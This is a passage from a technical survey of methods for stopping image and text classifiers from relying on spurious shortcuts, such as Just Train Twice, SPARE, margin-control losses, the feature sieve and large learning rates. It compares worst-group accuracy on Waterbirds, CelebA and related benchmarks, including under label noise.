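Learning from failure also assumes that the labels are correct, though Nam and colleagues don't list this assumption. If an image of a three in the usual colour for threes is mislabelled "seven", the biased network predicts "three" from the colour and has a high loss, just as it would on a real seven in the wrong colour. Both images get a high weight, so the wrong label has a strong influence on the main network's training. *SelecMix* (2022) describes the same difficulty for any method that has to identify bias-conflicting examples.

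Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, measured the damage by replacing some labels with random ones. In a set of 54,000 digits, 1% were bias-conflicting. Replacing 10% of the labels produced almost 5,000 wrong ones, so mislabelled images outnumbered bias-conflicting images by about nine to one.

| Dataset | Bias-conflicting images | Labels replaced | Standard training | Learning from failure |
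|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 10% | 39.2% | 29.9% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 50% | 70.1% | 58.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 10% | 25.4% | 24.5% |
| BAR | – | 10% | 54.4% | 53.6% |
| Faces | – | 10% | 71.4% | 54.4% |

Learning from failure did worse than standard training in every row, and on the face images it was only slightly better than guessing between two classes. Ahn and Yun plotted the weights given to images after training and found that the weights of mislabelled bias-aligned images overlapped with those of correctly labelled bias-conflicting images.

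Generalised cross-entropy makes the problem worse. Zhang and Sabuncu designed it to keep a network from learning wrong labels, so the biased network does not learn them. Its loss on mislabelled images stays high, and the main network's training therefore gives those images more weight. Cleaning the data first does not solve this. Ahn and Yun tried several standard methods for removing mislabelled images, but these also removed many bias-conflicting ones, because both kinds are hard for a network to learn.

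## Can the examples that break the shortcut be found more reliably?

Learning from failure adjusts the weight of every example throughout training, so the examples it emphasises keep changing. Just Train Twice, the two-round method of Liu and colleagues, selects them only once. The first round is standard training for a limited number of epochs, or passes through the training data. The examples that the network $\hat f$ then misclassifies form the error set:

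$$E = \{(x_i, y_i) : \hat f(x_i) \neq y_i\}$$

In the second round, a new network trains on all the data, with extra weight on this set:

$$J(\theta) = \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives standard training, while $\lambda = 50$ counts each example in the error set as if it appeared 50 times. The first round has to stop early because a large network eventually classifies every training example correctly, leaving the error set empty. On Waterbirds, the method worked best when the first round lasted 40 to 60 epochs.

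### What the error set contains

The method's error set contained most of the worst group on both Waterbirds and CelebA, but most of the examples in the set came from other groups. On Waterbirds, it contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which made up 19.1% of the set, compared with 1.2% of the training data. On CelebA, it contained 94.7% of the blond men, who made up 9.4% of the set, compared with 0.9% of the training data.

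Liu and colleagues also report how much more common each group is in the error set than in the data. We can use these ratios to estimate what the Waterbirds error set contained.

| Group | Training images | Images in the error set | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 87.5% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | about 69 | about 37% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | about 136 | about 13% |
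| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | about 4 | about 0.1% |

More than half of the set is waterbirds on water, which are bias-aligned. By the same calculation, about three quarters of the CelebA set are blond women. Liu and colleagues suspect that unbalanced labels are the cause. Only 23% of the birds are waterbirds and 15% of the people are blond, so a network early in training often misclassifies them regardless of the spurious feature.

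These extra examples help. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of the method's benefit comes from balancing the labels.

The bias-aligned share can be large even without such an imbalance. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, suppose that a share $r$ of the examples is bias-aligned and that the network's prediction departs from the shortcut in a share $\epsilon$ of cases. The share of bias-conflicting examples among its errors is then

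$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-r)}{\epsilon r + (1-\epsilon)(1-r)}$$

With 95% bias-aligned examples and $\epsilon = 0.02$, bias-conflicting examples make up 72% of the set. If $\epsilon$ rises to 0.1, their share falls to 32%. Bias-aligned examples are so common that they make up much of the set even when the error rate on them is low.

In another test on Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues replaced every example in the error set with a random example from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, to 86%. The method apparently works because of how much weight each group gets, and the particular images the first network got wrong are not especially informative.

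That may not hold when a researcher keeps only a small part of the data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* argues that the usual scores for an example's difficulty mostly reflect its spurious feature. Its method scores the difficulty of the core feature and the spurious feature separately. Standard training on the examples this method selected, as few as 10% of the original data, outperformed established debiasing methods.

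The other test updated the error set during the second round, using the second network's errors. Updating it every 10 epochs lowered worst-group accuracy to 77.1%, and every 20 epochs to 72.1%. Accuracy was 86.8% with updates every 30 epochs and 88.6% with updates every 50, no worse than with a fixed set. Frequent updates probably hurt because a bias-conflicting example leaves the set, and loses its extra weight, as soon as the network classifies it correctly. The network can then go back to relying on the shortcut.

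Liu and colleagues saw similar swings in CVaR DRO, which focuses at each step on the examples with the highest current loss. At some points in training on Waterbirds, those examples included only about 20% of the worst group.

### Separating groups in the first epochs

The error set misses almost two thirds of the landbirds on water, although they are bias-conflicting. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, look at the network's outputs instead of its errors. They prove that a wide network with one hidden layer behaves almost like a linear model in its first training steps. During this phase, the contribution of a spurious feature to the output grows in proportion to

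$$\lVert v_s \rVert^2 \, \frac{n_{\text{same}} - n_{\text{other}}}{n}$$

where $\lVert v_s \rVert$ is the strength of the feature, and $n_{\text{same}}$ and $n_{\text{other}}$ are the numbers of examples with this feature in the class it accompanies and in the other class.

The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds on land backgrounds, a difference of 3,442, and 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds on water backgrounds, a difference of 873. If both backgrounds are equally strong features, land pushes the output towards "landbird" about four times as strongly as water pushes it towards "waterbird". Early in training, the network may call almost every bird a landbird. Its errors would then not separate waterbirds on land from waterbirds on water, but its outputs for the two groups would still differ.

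The method, called SPARE, uses this difference in three steps:

1. Train the network for one or two epochs.
2. Within each class, sort the examples into clusters with similar outputs. A standard measure of how well the clusters separate determines their number.
3. Continue training, drawing examples from small clusters more often and from large clusters less often.

SPARE reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 83.1% for Just Train Twice in the same table. Better groups may explain only a small part of this gap. When Yang and colleagues combined SPARE's groups with Just Train Twice's weighting, accuracy was 86.2%, a gain of 3.1 points, which is smaller than the variation between runs. The remaining 5.4 points came from SPARE's sampling method.

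Yang and colleagues also applied SPARE to Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad classes and no known shortcut. The clusters showed that the network was using green leaves to recognise insects, and that it mistook many frogs for insects. They then labelled the backgrounds of frogs and insects by hand to check the groups. SPARE had found 92.8% of the minority examples and Just Train Twice 82.6%. Retraining with either method raised accuracy on the rarer group of frogs from 80.8% to 92.3%. On the rarer group of insects, SPARE raised accuracy from 91.7% to 92.9%, while Just Train Twice lowered it to 75.0%.

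SPARE still needs a stopping epoch, but the theory narrows the search to the first few epochs. On the standard benchmarks, Yang and colleagues chose the epoch using validation images with group labels. On Restricted ImageNet, they chose it by visually inspecting the clusters after two, four, six and eight epochs.

### A biased network that never sees the real images

Lee and colleagues found that learning from failure works better when the biased network's training data contains few bias-conflicting images. Their method filters these images out with several additional biased networks and needs no labels for the spurious feature. *Diffusing DeBias* (Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces the biased network's training images with generated ones. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into images by removing the noise step by step. Trained on biased data,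 the model mostly reproduces the common combinations, so a request for a waterbird usually produces one on water.

They generate 1,000 images per class and train the biased network on these alone. It cannot memorise the real bias-conflicting images because it never sees them. They then run it on the real training images and use the results in one of two ways:

- **As groups.** They treat an image as bias-conflicting if the biased network misclassifies it with a loss more than three standard deviations above the mean, then train the main network with Group DRO on the inferred groups.
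- **As weights.** They insert the biased network into learning from failure in place of the original one and keep it fixed.

On Waterbirds, the version with groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.8% and the version with weights reached 91.6%. Both are close to the 91.4% that Group DRO reached with true group labels and well above the 78.0% of the original learning from failure. On BAR, which contains photographs of six actions, the version with weights scored 72.8%, ten points above the original method but only about four above the standard network that Do and colleagues trained on the same images.

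Ciranni and colleagues also report that sorting images into bias-aligned and bias-conflicting by whether the biased network misclassifies them is 89% accurate on Waterbirds and 96% accurate on face photographs. Labelling every image bias-aligned would be 95% and 99.5% accurate. If the reported figures are ordinary accuracies, at most 31% of the Waterbirds images that the network misclassifies are bias-conflicting. The threshold on the loss is meant to remove some of the bias-aligned images from this group. It made little difference on Waterbirds, but on the faces it raised accuracy on bias-conflicting images from 71.4% to 74.7%.

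The main drawback is having to train the generator, which took about 14 hours on one graphics card for 19,200 small face images. Ciranni and colleagues also warn that the generated images may be worse when the dataset is very small.

### Blurring images after training

Once a network fits all its training images, its errors and losses no longer identify the bias-conflicting ones. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, argues that the network classifies bias-aligned images by a shared rule but has to memorise many bias-conflicting ones individually, and that memorised answers should be more fragile. Kumar tests this by blurring each training image and recording whether the predicted class changes.

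On Waterbirds, it changed for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. The test flagged 462 images, of which 169 (36.6%) were bias-conflicting. Those 169 were 70.4% of all the bias-conflicting images.

Kumar then divided each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrained the network, drawing equally from all four groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the same procedure used the true groups. The false alarms do limited harm because they only give extra weight to correctly labelled images.

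This simple test needs no stopping epoch or group labels, but the evidence for it comes from a single run on one dataset with one strength of blur. Memorisation also may not fully explain the result. A strong blur removes the details of the bird but leaves the colours of the background, so the network may change its answer because only the shortcut remains visible. If so, the test would work for backgrounds but could fail when the shortcut is a fine detail, such as a small mark on a medical image.

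### Keeping the groups in the network

The methods above discard their groups after training the final network. Garg and colleagues build the groups into the network, which they call a neural classification tree. It starts with one output per class. After a round of training, each output splits into an "easy" one, for the examples of its class that the network classified correctly, and a "hard" one for the rest. The network then learns to predict these finer categories. With two classes, it has four outputs, and it predicts the class that the highest one belongs to.

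On Waterbirds, the hard outputs included 82.2% of landbirds on water and 74.4% of waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 63.3% for standard training. Garg and colleagues used no group labels, even for tuning. They chose how many times to split the tree based on the lowest validation accuracy among the inferred groups.

On CelebA, the hard "blond" output captured 73.3% of blond men, but the easy one captured only 74.2% of blond women. Blond women are more than sixteen times as common, so if most of the remaining women went to the hard output, they would outnumber the blond men there several times over. Garg and colleagues acknowledge this risk for unbalanced data and note that the method also fails if the bias-conflicting examples are easy to learn.

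### Why wrong labels look like broken shortcuts

Learning from failure gives mislabelled images extra weight because their loss is as high as that of bias-conflicting images. Other methods that select examples by their errors have the same weakness. If 10% of the labels in Waterbirds were wrong, about 350 landbirds on land would be labelled "waterbird", compared with about 50 correctly labelled waterbirds on land.

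With more training, the network learns something about birds, and the two kinds of image begin to differ. Jung, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, studied this difference using self-influence, a standard tool for finding wrong labels. It estimates how much the loss on an example would rise if that example were left out of the training data. A mislabelled image has a high self-influence because nothing else in the data supports its label. A seagull in a desert has the wrong background, but other seagulls still help the network recognise it.

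As a result, self-influence was poor at finding bias-conflicting examples in trained networks, with a precision mostly below 25%. Jung and colleagues improved it by using a network trained for only five epochs with generalised cross-entropy, which has learned little beyond the shortcut. Bias-conflicting examples stand out in such a network because it has barely learned the core feature, but for the same reason it can't distinguish a correctly labelled seagull in a desert from an image with a wrong label.

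*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh et al., 2022) therefore replaces the loss with the network's uncertainty, which depends on the image but not on its label. Suppose the network gives a landbird on land a 99% probability of being a landbird. If the image is mislabeled as a waterbird, the loss is high (4.6), but the uncertainty is low. For a correctly labeled waterbird on land, where the bird and background don't match, the network might give "waterbird" a 40% probability. The loss is lower (0.9), but the uncertainty is high.

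Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, compare the training images with a reference set of bias-conflicting images that have correct labels. Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to shift weight from the training images to the reference images, where the cost depends on how far apart two images are in the features of a pretrained network. Weight can move only between images with the same label. The calculation gives each training image a number $f_i$, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image had more weight. Its weight in training is then proportional to

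$$e^{-f_i/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ controls how much the weights differ. A landbird on land with the label "waterbird" has to match real waterbirds on land. It looks unlike them, so it gets a low weight. Typical waterbirds on water also get a low weight, because their background is different.

Jo and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after flipping a share of the training labels at random. They took the figures for Just Train Twice and the uncertainty method from Oh and colleagues.

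| Method | No flipped labels | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| Label correction by similar images | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| Uncertainty | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| Optimal transport | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

Just Train Twice scores far below random guessing, probably because it gives mislabelled images extra weight. When 20% of landbirds on land are mislabelled, correct labels outnumber wrong ones four to one. If the error set contains the mislabelled images and each counts more than four times, wrong labels outweigh correct ones in the second network's training.

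Label correction by similar images can fail when most of an image's closest neighbours are also mislabelled. Jo and colleagues made this possible by flipping labels only among the bias-conflicting images. At a flip rate of 60%, the accuracy of label correction fell to 7.5%, while optimal transport still reached 78.3%.

The researchers supply optimal transport with labelled bias-conflicting examples, so it does not have to discover them. The reference set for Waterbirds has 599 of these, more than twice as many as the training set. A random tenth of them was enough to reach 89.8%. Jo and colleagues also tried the whole validation set without group labels and reached 89.3%, probably helped by the balanced backgrounds in that set.

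Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, try to avoid group labels by comparing several pretrained networks. In each network's features, they look for images that lie closer to the average of another class than to that of their own. They then rescale the features of the network they want to correct, to suppress the difference between these outliers and the rest of their class. An outlier gets extra weight only if the rescaling brings it back to its labelled class. This should happen for a waterbird on land once the background matters less, but not for a landbird labelled "waterbird", because the bird is still a landbird. The test can work only if the network has already learned enough about birds.

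### What each method requires

The table compares these requirements, with worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds before and after each method as its own paper reports it.

| Method | When it selects or weights examples | Extra model | Use of group labels | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | After a tuned number of epochs | First network | Tuning | 72.6% → 86.7% |
| SPARE | After one or two epochs | None | Choosing the epoch | 62.6% → 91.6% |
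| Diffusion images | After training on generated images | Generator and biased network | None | 62.6% → 91.6% |
| Blur test | After full training | First network | None | 57.3% → 80.8% |
| Classification tree | After each round | None | None | 63.3% → 88.0% |
| Optimal transport | Before training | Pretrained network | Reference set and tuning | 62.6% → 90.9% |

The scores do not rank the methods reliably, since even the results of standard training differ by 15 points. The three methods that don't use group labels also depend on assumptions that are hard to check without those labels: that the generator leaves out rare combinations, that the shortcut survives blurring, or that bias-conflicting examples are hard to learn at first.

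## Can other losses or optimisers keep a single network off the shortcut?

Methods that single out bias-conflicting examples usually need a second network or a second round of training. Spectral decoupling needs neither, and Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, argue that it works for a different reason from the one its inventors gave. They first ask why standard training on tasks like CelebA produces a network that relies on gender as well as hair. Hair, the core feature, determines the label almost perfectly, so a network could bring its loss close to zero using hair alone.

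### A linear model that prefers the shortcut

Puli and colleagues reproduce the puzzle with a linear model. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and consists of 300 numbers:

- The first is $10a$, where the spurious feature $a$ equals the label in 90% of the training examples.
- The second is the label $y$ itself, which is the core feature.
- The other 298 are random noise.

They trained the model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data in which $a$ equals the label only 10% of the time. The second number alone is enough to classify every example correctly. The model classified every training example correctly, with a loss of about $10^{-9}$, but its test accuracy was below 40%, with about 90% on bias-aligned examples and about 30% on bias-conflicting ones. It had learned the shortcut and used the noise to memorise the training examples that the shortcut misclassifies.

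Both features are linear here, so neither is simpler in the sense of Shah and colleagues, who count the linear pieces in a boundary. They differ only in scale. Scale matters because of a known theorem about gradient descent. If a linear model can classify all its training examples, minimising cross-entropy makes the weights grow forever, and their direction approaches that of the shortest weight vector with a margin of at least 1 on every example:

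$$\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, w^\top x_i \ge 1 \text{ for all } i$$

This is the maximum-margin solution. A case with more noise shows why it favours the shortcut. Suppose that each of the 1,000 training examples has 10,000 noise numbers and that 10 of the examples are bias-conflicting.

1. With the core feature alone, a weight of 1 gives every example a margin of 1. The squared length of the weight vector is 1.
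2. With the shortcut, a weight of 0.1 on $10a$ gives the bias-aligned examples a margin of 1 and the others −1. The squared length is only 0.01.
3. Each bias-conflicting example now needs 2 more units of margin. The squares of its noise numbers add up to about 10,000, so adding its noise to the weights, multiplied by $2y/10{,}000$, supplies them. The noise of different examples barely overlaps, and doing this for all ten adds $10 \times 4/10{,}000 = 0.004$.

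The total squared length is about 0.014, a seventieth of what the core feature requires. A model could also rely partly on the core feature and partly on memorising. But by the bound in Puli and colleagues' proof, any solution that relies more on the core feature than on the shortcut has a squared length of at least about 0.07 in this example.

Their theorem covers $n$ training examples with $d$ numbers each, of which $k$ examples are bias-conflicting, and a spurious feature of scale $B$. For large enough $n$, the maximum-margin solution relies more on the shortcut with a probability of at least $1 - 1/(3n)$ if

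$$k < \frac{n}{10}, \qquad d \ge C_1 k\log(3n), \qquad B > C_2\sqrt{d/k}$$

Accuracy on new bias-conflicting examples is then at most 50%. The theorem can hold even when there are more examples than weights, so the model's size is not the only cause of the low accuracy. However, the constants in the proof are so large ($C_1$ is about 5.6 million) that the theorem does not cover a model with 300 inputs. The evidence at that scale comes from the simulation.

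The theory also helps explain why reweighting and Group DRO need early stopping or a strong penalty on the weights. Giving some examples more weight does not change the maximum-margin solution, so its effect fades if training goes on long enough. Ordinary weight decay does not solve the problem either. In a version with 800 inputs, it raised the linear model's test accuracy to about 50% at best, and stronger decay made the model worse. A tight limit on the length of the weights favours the feature with the larger scale.

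### Why equal margins favour the core feature

Suppose instead that every training example must have the same margin $b$. Write $w_s$, $w_c$ and $w_e$ for the weights on the spurious feature, the core feature and the noise, and $\delta$ for an example's noise. The condition is then

$$w_c + B w_s\, ya + y\, w_e^\top\delta = b$$

for every example. With more examples than weights, there are more equations than unknowns, and random noise will almost never satisfy them all, so $w_e$ must be zero. That leaves a margin of $w_c + Bw_s$ for bias-aligned examples and $w_c - Bw_s$ for bias-conflicting ones. As in the earlier two-input model of spectral decoupling, these can be equal only if $w_s = 0$, so the model uses only the core feature.

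Puli and colleagues propose margin control, which uses losses that fall as the margin grows to some threshold and rise beyond it. In the table, $\ell(m) = \log(1+e^{-m})$ is the usual loss at margin $m$, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1.

| Loss | Formula | Margin with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Damped | $\ell\big(m(1-\sigma(m/T))\big)$ | $1.28\,T$ |
| Stitched | $\ell(m)$ up to $u$, then $\ell(2u-m)$ | $u$ |
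| Log penalty | $\ell(m) + \lambda\log(1+m^2)$ | 2.6 for $\lambda = 0.1$ |
| Spectral decoupling | $\ell(m) + \lambda m^2$ | 1.2 for $\lambda = 0.1$ |

All four brought the linear model to perfect or nearly perfect test accuracy. They also worked on a small neural network with 200 hidden units. With standard training, that network's test accuracy was still below 50% after 40,000 epochs.

Pezeshki and colleagues' theorem on gradient starvation cannot explain why spectral decoupling works in this example. The theorem assumes that the network treats different examples as almost unrelated, but here all examples with the same label and the same spurious feature strongly resemble each other. The equal-margin account does explain why it works. The two accounts still overlap, because Pezeshki and colleagues' derivation also ends with every example at the same margin.

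### Photographs and comments

Puli and colleagues then tested the losses on CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments and the spurious features are mentions of demographic groups. They used pretrained networks, ResNet-50 for images and the language model BERT for text. The competing methods included Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast, which trains a second network to represent examples with the same label alike even if they seem to come from different groups.

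Both numbers in each cell are worst-group accuracies. The team chose the settings for the first using validation data with group labels, and for the second using only the average accuracy over the classes.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.8% / 57.5% | 70.8% / 69.1% | 60.1% / 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% / 53.3% | 71.7% / 71.7% | 69.9% / 53.4% |
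| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1% / 67.8% | 68.0% / 60.0% | 68.8% / 61.4% |
| Damped | 79.4% / 70.8% | 78.6% / 74.8% | 69.6% / 65.6% |
| Stitched | 81.1% / 76.7% | 75.9% / 74.5% | 67.8% / 66.0% |
| Log penalty | 82.8% / 74.2% | 78.2% / 77.9% | 68.4% / 66.8% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4% / 70.3% | 80.5% / 78.7% | 69.9% / 67.8% |

The results without group labels for tuning are more impressive. All four losses beat standard training on every dataset, while Just Train Twice did worse than standard training on two of the three. Margin control also takes no longer than standard training. An epoch on CelebA took about 20 minutes, compared with an average of 80 for Just Train Twice and 180 for Correct-n-Contrast.

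The margin over the competitors is less certain. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues had reported 86.7% for Just Train Twice, 15 points higher than in this table. They had found that the first round should last 40 to 60 epochs, but Puli and colleagues tried only 10, 20 and 30. Each figure in the table is also the mean of just two runs, and the standard deviation for standard training on CelebA was 9.4 points.

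Like the version of spectral decoupling with four settings, the losses had separate settings for each class, so some of the gain may come from balancing the classes. The comparison does not include standard training with a similar correction, which would have shown how much.

### Wrong labels and imperfect core features

The argument for equal margins assumes that the core feature always gives the right label, but in Arjovsky and colleagues' two-class coloured digits, a quarter of the labels are wrong. A network that classifies only by shape then has a margin of $b$ on three quarters of the examples and $-b$ on the rest. It can equalise the margins only by memorising the wrong labels, so equal margins are no longer a sign that the network has found the core feature.

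CelebA violates the assumption too. Puli and colleagues trained a network on a subset in which all four groups were the same size, so that gender no longer predicted hair colour. The network reached only 89% accuracy on the worst group, and many of its apparent errors were photographs of blond people labelled "not blond". Margin control helped on CelebA anyway, so it evidently works despite some wrong labels, but the theory provides no estimate of how many.

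Large networks leave another gap, because they can also equalise the margins by memorising the exceptions to the shortcut. All the networks in the table above are large enough to do this. The results suggest that training tends to find better solutions than memorisation, perhaps helped by weight decay, but Puli and colleagues have not proved this.

### Erasing easy features from the early layers

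Margin control acts only on a network's output. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, act on its inner layers instead. They assume that easy features appear in the early layers and crowd out harder ones further up. Their method attaches a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer and alternates between two steps:

1. **Identify.** The main network trains as usual. The auxiliary network learns to predict the label from the intermediate layer, but its gradient does not flow back into the main network, so it can only use features that are already there.
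2. **Erase.** At regular intervals, the auxiliary network is frozen while the layers below it change so that its predictions become uninformative.

The loss in the second step is the cross-entropy between the auxiliary prediction $\hat{y}_{aux}$ and equal probabilities for all $n$ classes:

$$L_f = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log \hat{y}_{aux,k}$$

With two classes, the loss is 2.31 when the auxiliary network is 99% sure of an answer and falls to its minimum of 0.69 at 50%. The position and size of the auxiliary network determine how complex a feature the sieve can erase. Unlike OccamNets, which build a preference for simple hypotheses into the architecture, the sieve adds nothing to the network that makes the final predictions.

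Tiwari and Shenoy tested the sieve on Shah and colleagues' joined images of digits and vehicles. They trained linear classifiers at each layer to predict the digit or the vehicle. After standard training, the vehicle could be partly decoded from early layers but became harder to decode in later ones. With the sieve, the digit became harder to decode early in the network, and the vehicle became easier to decode in later layers.

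The effect on the network's answers was smaller. Tiwari and Shenoy chose the settings on validation images with random digits, to favour the vehicles. On test images with random digits, the network scored 62.4%, compared with 58.1% for standard training. A network that Shah and colleagues trained on the vehicles alone had reached 95.4%. The sieve had stopped the network from relying on the digits, but the network had learned little about vehicles. The sieve worked far better on red and green digits, where accuracy with random colours rose from 57.0% to 99.5%.

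On more realistic images, Tiwari and Shenoy report large gains:

| Dataset | Measure | Standard training | Feature sieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, tuned on ordinary data | Accuracy | 35.3% | 65.8% |
| BAR, tuned on some of the test images | Accuracy | 51.9% | 72.1% |
| CelebA | Unbiased accuracy | 70.3% | 89.0% |
| NICO (animals in unfamiliar settings) | Accuracy | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool standard networks) | Accuracy | 24.9% | 40.0% |

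Weak baselines explain part of this. Do and colleagues' standard network scored 68.5% on BAR, more than the sieve did when tuned on ordinary data. The 70.3% on CelebA is Nam and colleagues' figure, ten points below what Shrestha and colleagues measured. Tiwari and Shenoy also tuned for unbiased accuracy on CelebA, which requires group labels in the validation data. For ImageNet-A, they started with a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on nine broad ImageNet classes, so some of the improvement may come from the pretraining.

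Vasudeva and colleagues (2023) use a simple model as a guide to what the main network should avoid. They add a penalty on the conditional mutual information between the two models' predictions:

$$\text{cross-entropy} + \lambda\, I\big(f(x);\, s(x) \mid y\big)$$

Here $f$ is the main network, $s$ is the simple model, and $I$ measures how much information one prediction gives about the other once the label $y$ is known. Suppose the simple model classifies by colour and is right for 95% of the examples in each of two classes. If the main network copies it, $I$ is 0.286 bits per example. If the main network instead classifies by shape and is always right, $I$ is zero, because its prediction is the same for every example in a class. Without the condition on the label, the penalty would also apply to this network, because it agrees with the simple model on the 95% of examples that the simple model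 gets right.

If colour matches the label in every training example, the simple model's answer never varies within a class, so the formula gives a penalty of zero whatever the main network does. Like learning from failure, the penalty needs some bias-conflicting examples to work.

### Large learning rates

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can matter as much as a special loss. In Puli and colleagues' experiments on CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of standard training varied by more than 20 points across combinations of learning rate and weight decay.

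Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied this systematically in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. In most of their experiments, they trained without weight decay and at a constant learning rate until the network classified every training example correctly. Across runs, they raised the rate until training became unstable. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy over this range of rates, measured as worst-group accuracy for CelebA and unbiased accuracy for the other datasets.

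| Dataset | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (ten classes) | Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST (ten classes) | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Colored MNIST (ten classes) | ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 35.2% | 47.8% |
| Joined digits and photographs (ten classes) | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Two digits side by side | ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
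| CelebA | Swin Transformer | 40.9% | 48.2% |

Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, and the effect was largest in the big convolutional networks. On CelebA, the gain was modest, and even the best network misclassified more than half of the group it did worst on.

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to what happens just after a network learns the shortcut. Large steps make its logits grow quickly, so it becomes very confident, including in its wrong answers on the bias-conflicting examples. In their Colored MNIST training set, 2.5% of the images were bias-conflicting, or one for every 39 bias-aligned images. In a two-class model with that mix, the bias-conflicting examples supply 16% of the total pull on the network if the shortcut gives them a margin of −2 and the bias-aligned examples a margin of 2. They supply 91% if the margins are −6 and 6. The large learning rate thus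 has a similar effect to the weights in learning from failure, but without a second network.

Their evidence for this mechanism is mainly a correlation. Networks ended up with higher unbiased accuracy when bias-conflicting examples had made up a larger share of the loss at some point in training.

Puli and colleagues had instead proposed that large learning rates and weight decay make margins more equal by keeping them from growing. Their best standard network on CelebA had a similar loss, about 0.4, on bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples. Barsbey and colleagues checked this explanation on their own networks by dividing the average loss on bias-aligned examples by the average loss on bias-conflicting ones, so equal losses would give a ratio of 1. On Colored MNIST, the ratio was 0.0039 with a low learning rate and 0.0034 with a high one. On the pairs of digits, it was 0.0095 with a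 low learning rate and 0.0000074 with a high one. The networks trained with a high learning rate were more robust, but their losses were less equal, which is the opposite of what Puli and colleagues' explanation predicts.

Both observations may be right for their own settings, but neither explanation seems to cover both settings. Puli and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks with weight decay and stopped early, when worst-group accuracy on validation data was highest. Barsbey and colleagues trained most of their networks to the end without weight decay.

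Tuning hyperparameters other than the learning rate also helps. In a separate comparison using ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST, accuracy was 92.2% with the best learning rate, 91.2% with tuned momentum, 90.3% with tuned batch size and 89.7% with tuned weight decay. Combining a high learning rate with weight decay raised it to 94.3%. A new method that beats standard training at a low learning rate may therefore only be making up for poorly chosen settings.

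### Learning features at a more even rate

Gradient descent tends to learn strong features before weak ones. Muon, a recent optimiser that developers have used to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4, largely removes this order. It takes the usual update for a weight matrix, splits it into singular directions, and makes the step equally large in each:

$$G = USV^\top, \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\, UV^\top$$

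If the singular values in $S$ are 10 and 0.1, ordinary gradient descent moves a hundred times as far in the first direction as in the second, while Muon moves equally far in both.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) show in *To Use or not to Use Muon* that whether the Muon optimiser helps against a shortcut depends on how strong the shortcut is. They added one bright pixel to each training image of a handwritten digit, at a position that revealed which digit it was. They trained a small convolutional network on these images and tested it on digits without the pixel.

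With a fainter pixel, ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reached higher peak accuracy than Muon. SGD learned the digit's shape first because it was the stronger feature, while Muon learned the shape and the pixel together. When the two disagreed, the SGD network mostly classified by shape, while the Muon network mostly used the pixel. With a bright enough pixel, Muon did better, because SGD learned the pixel first and Muon still learned some of the shape. These comparisons use each network's peak accuracy on images without the pixel, and a researcher who didn't know about the shortcut could not tell when that peak occurred.

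Yunis tested Muon on the joined images of digits and vehicles, where the shortcut is about as dominant as possible, and the network still ignored the vehicles. This conflicts with a simple reading of the pixel experiment, that Muon should help most against a dominant shortcut. The results may differ because the neglected feature in the pixel experiment was the shape of a digit, which is easy to learn. Muon's equal steps may help little if the core feature requires many layers to work together before it predicts anything.

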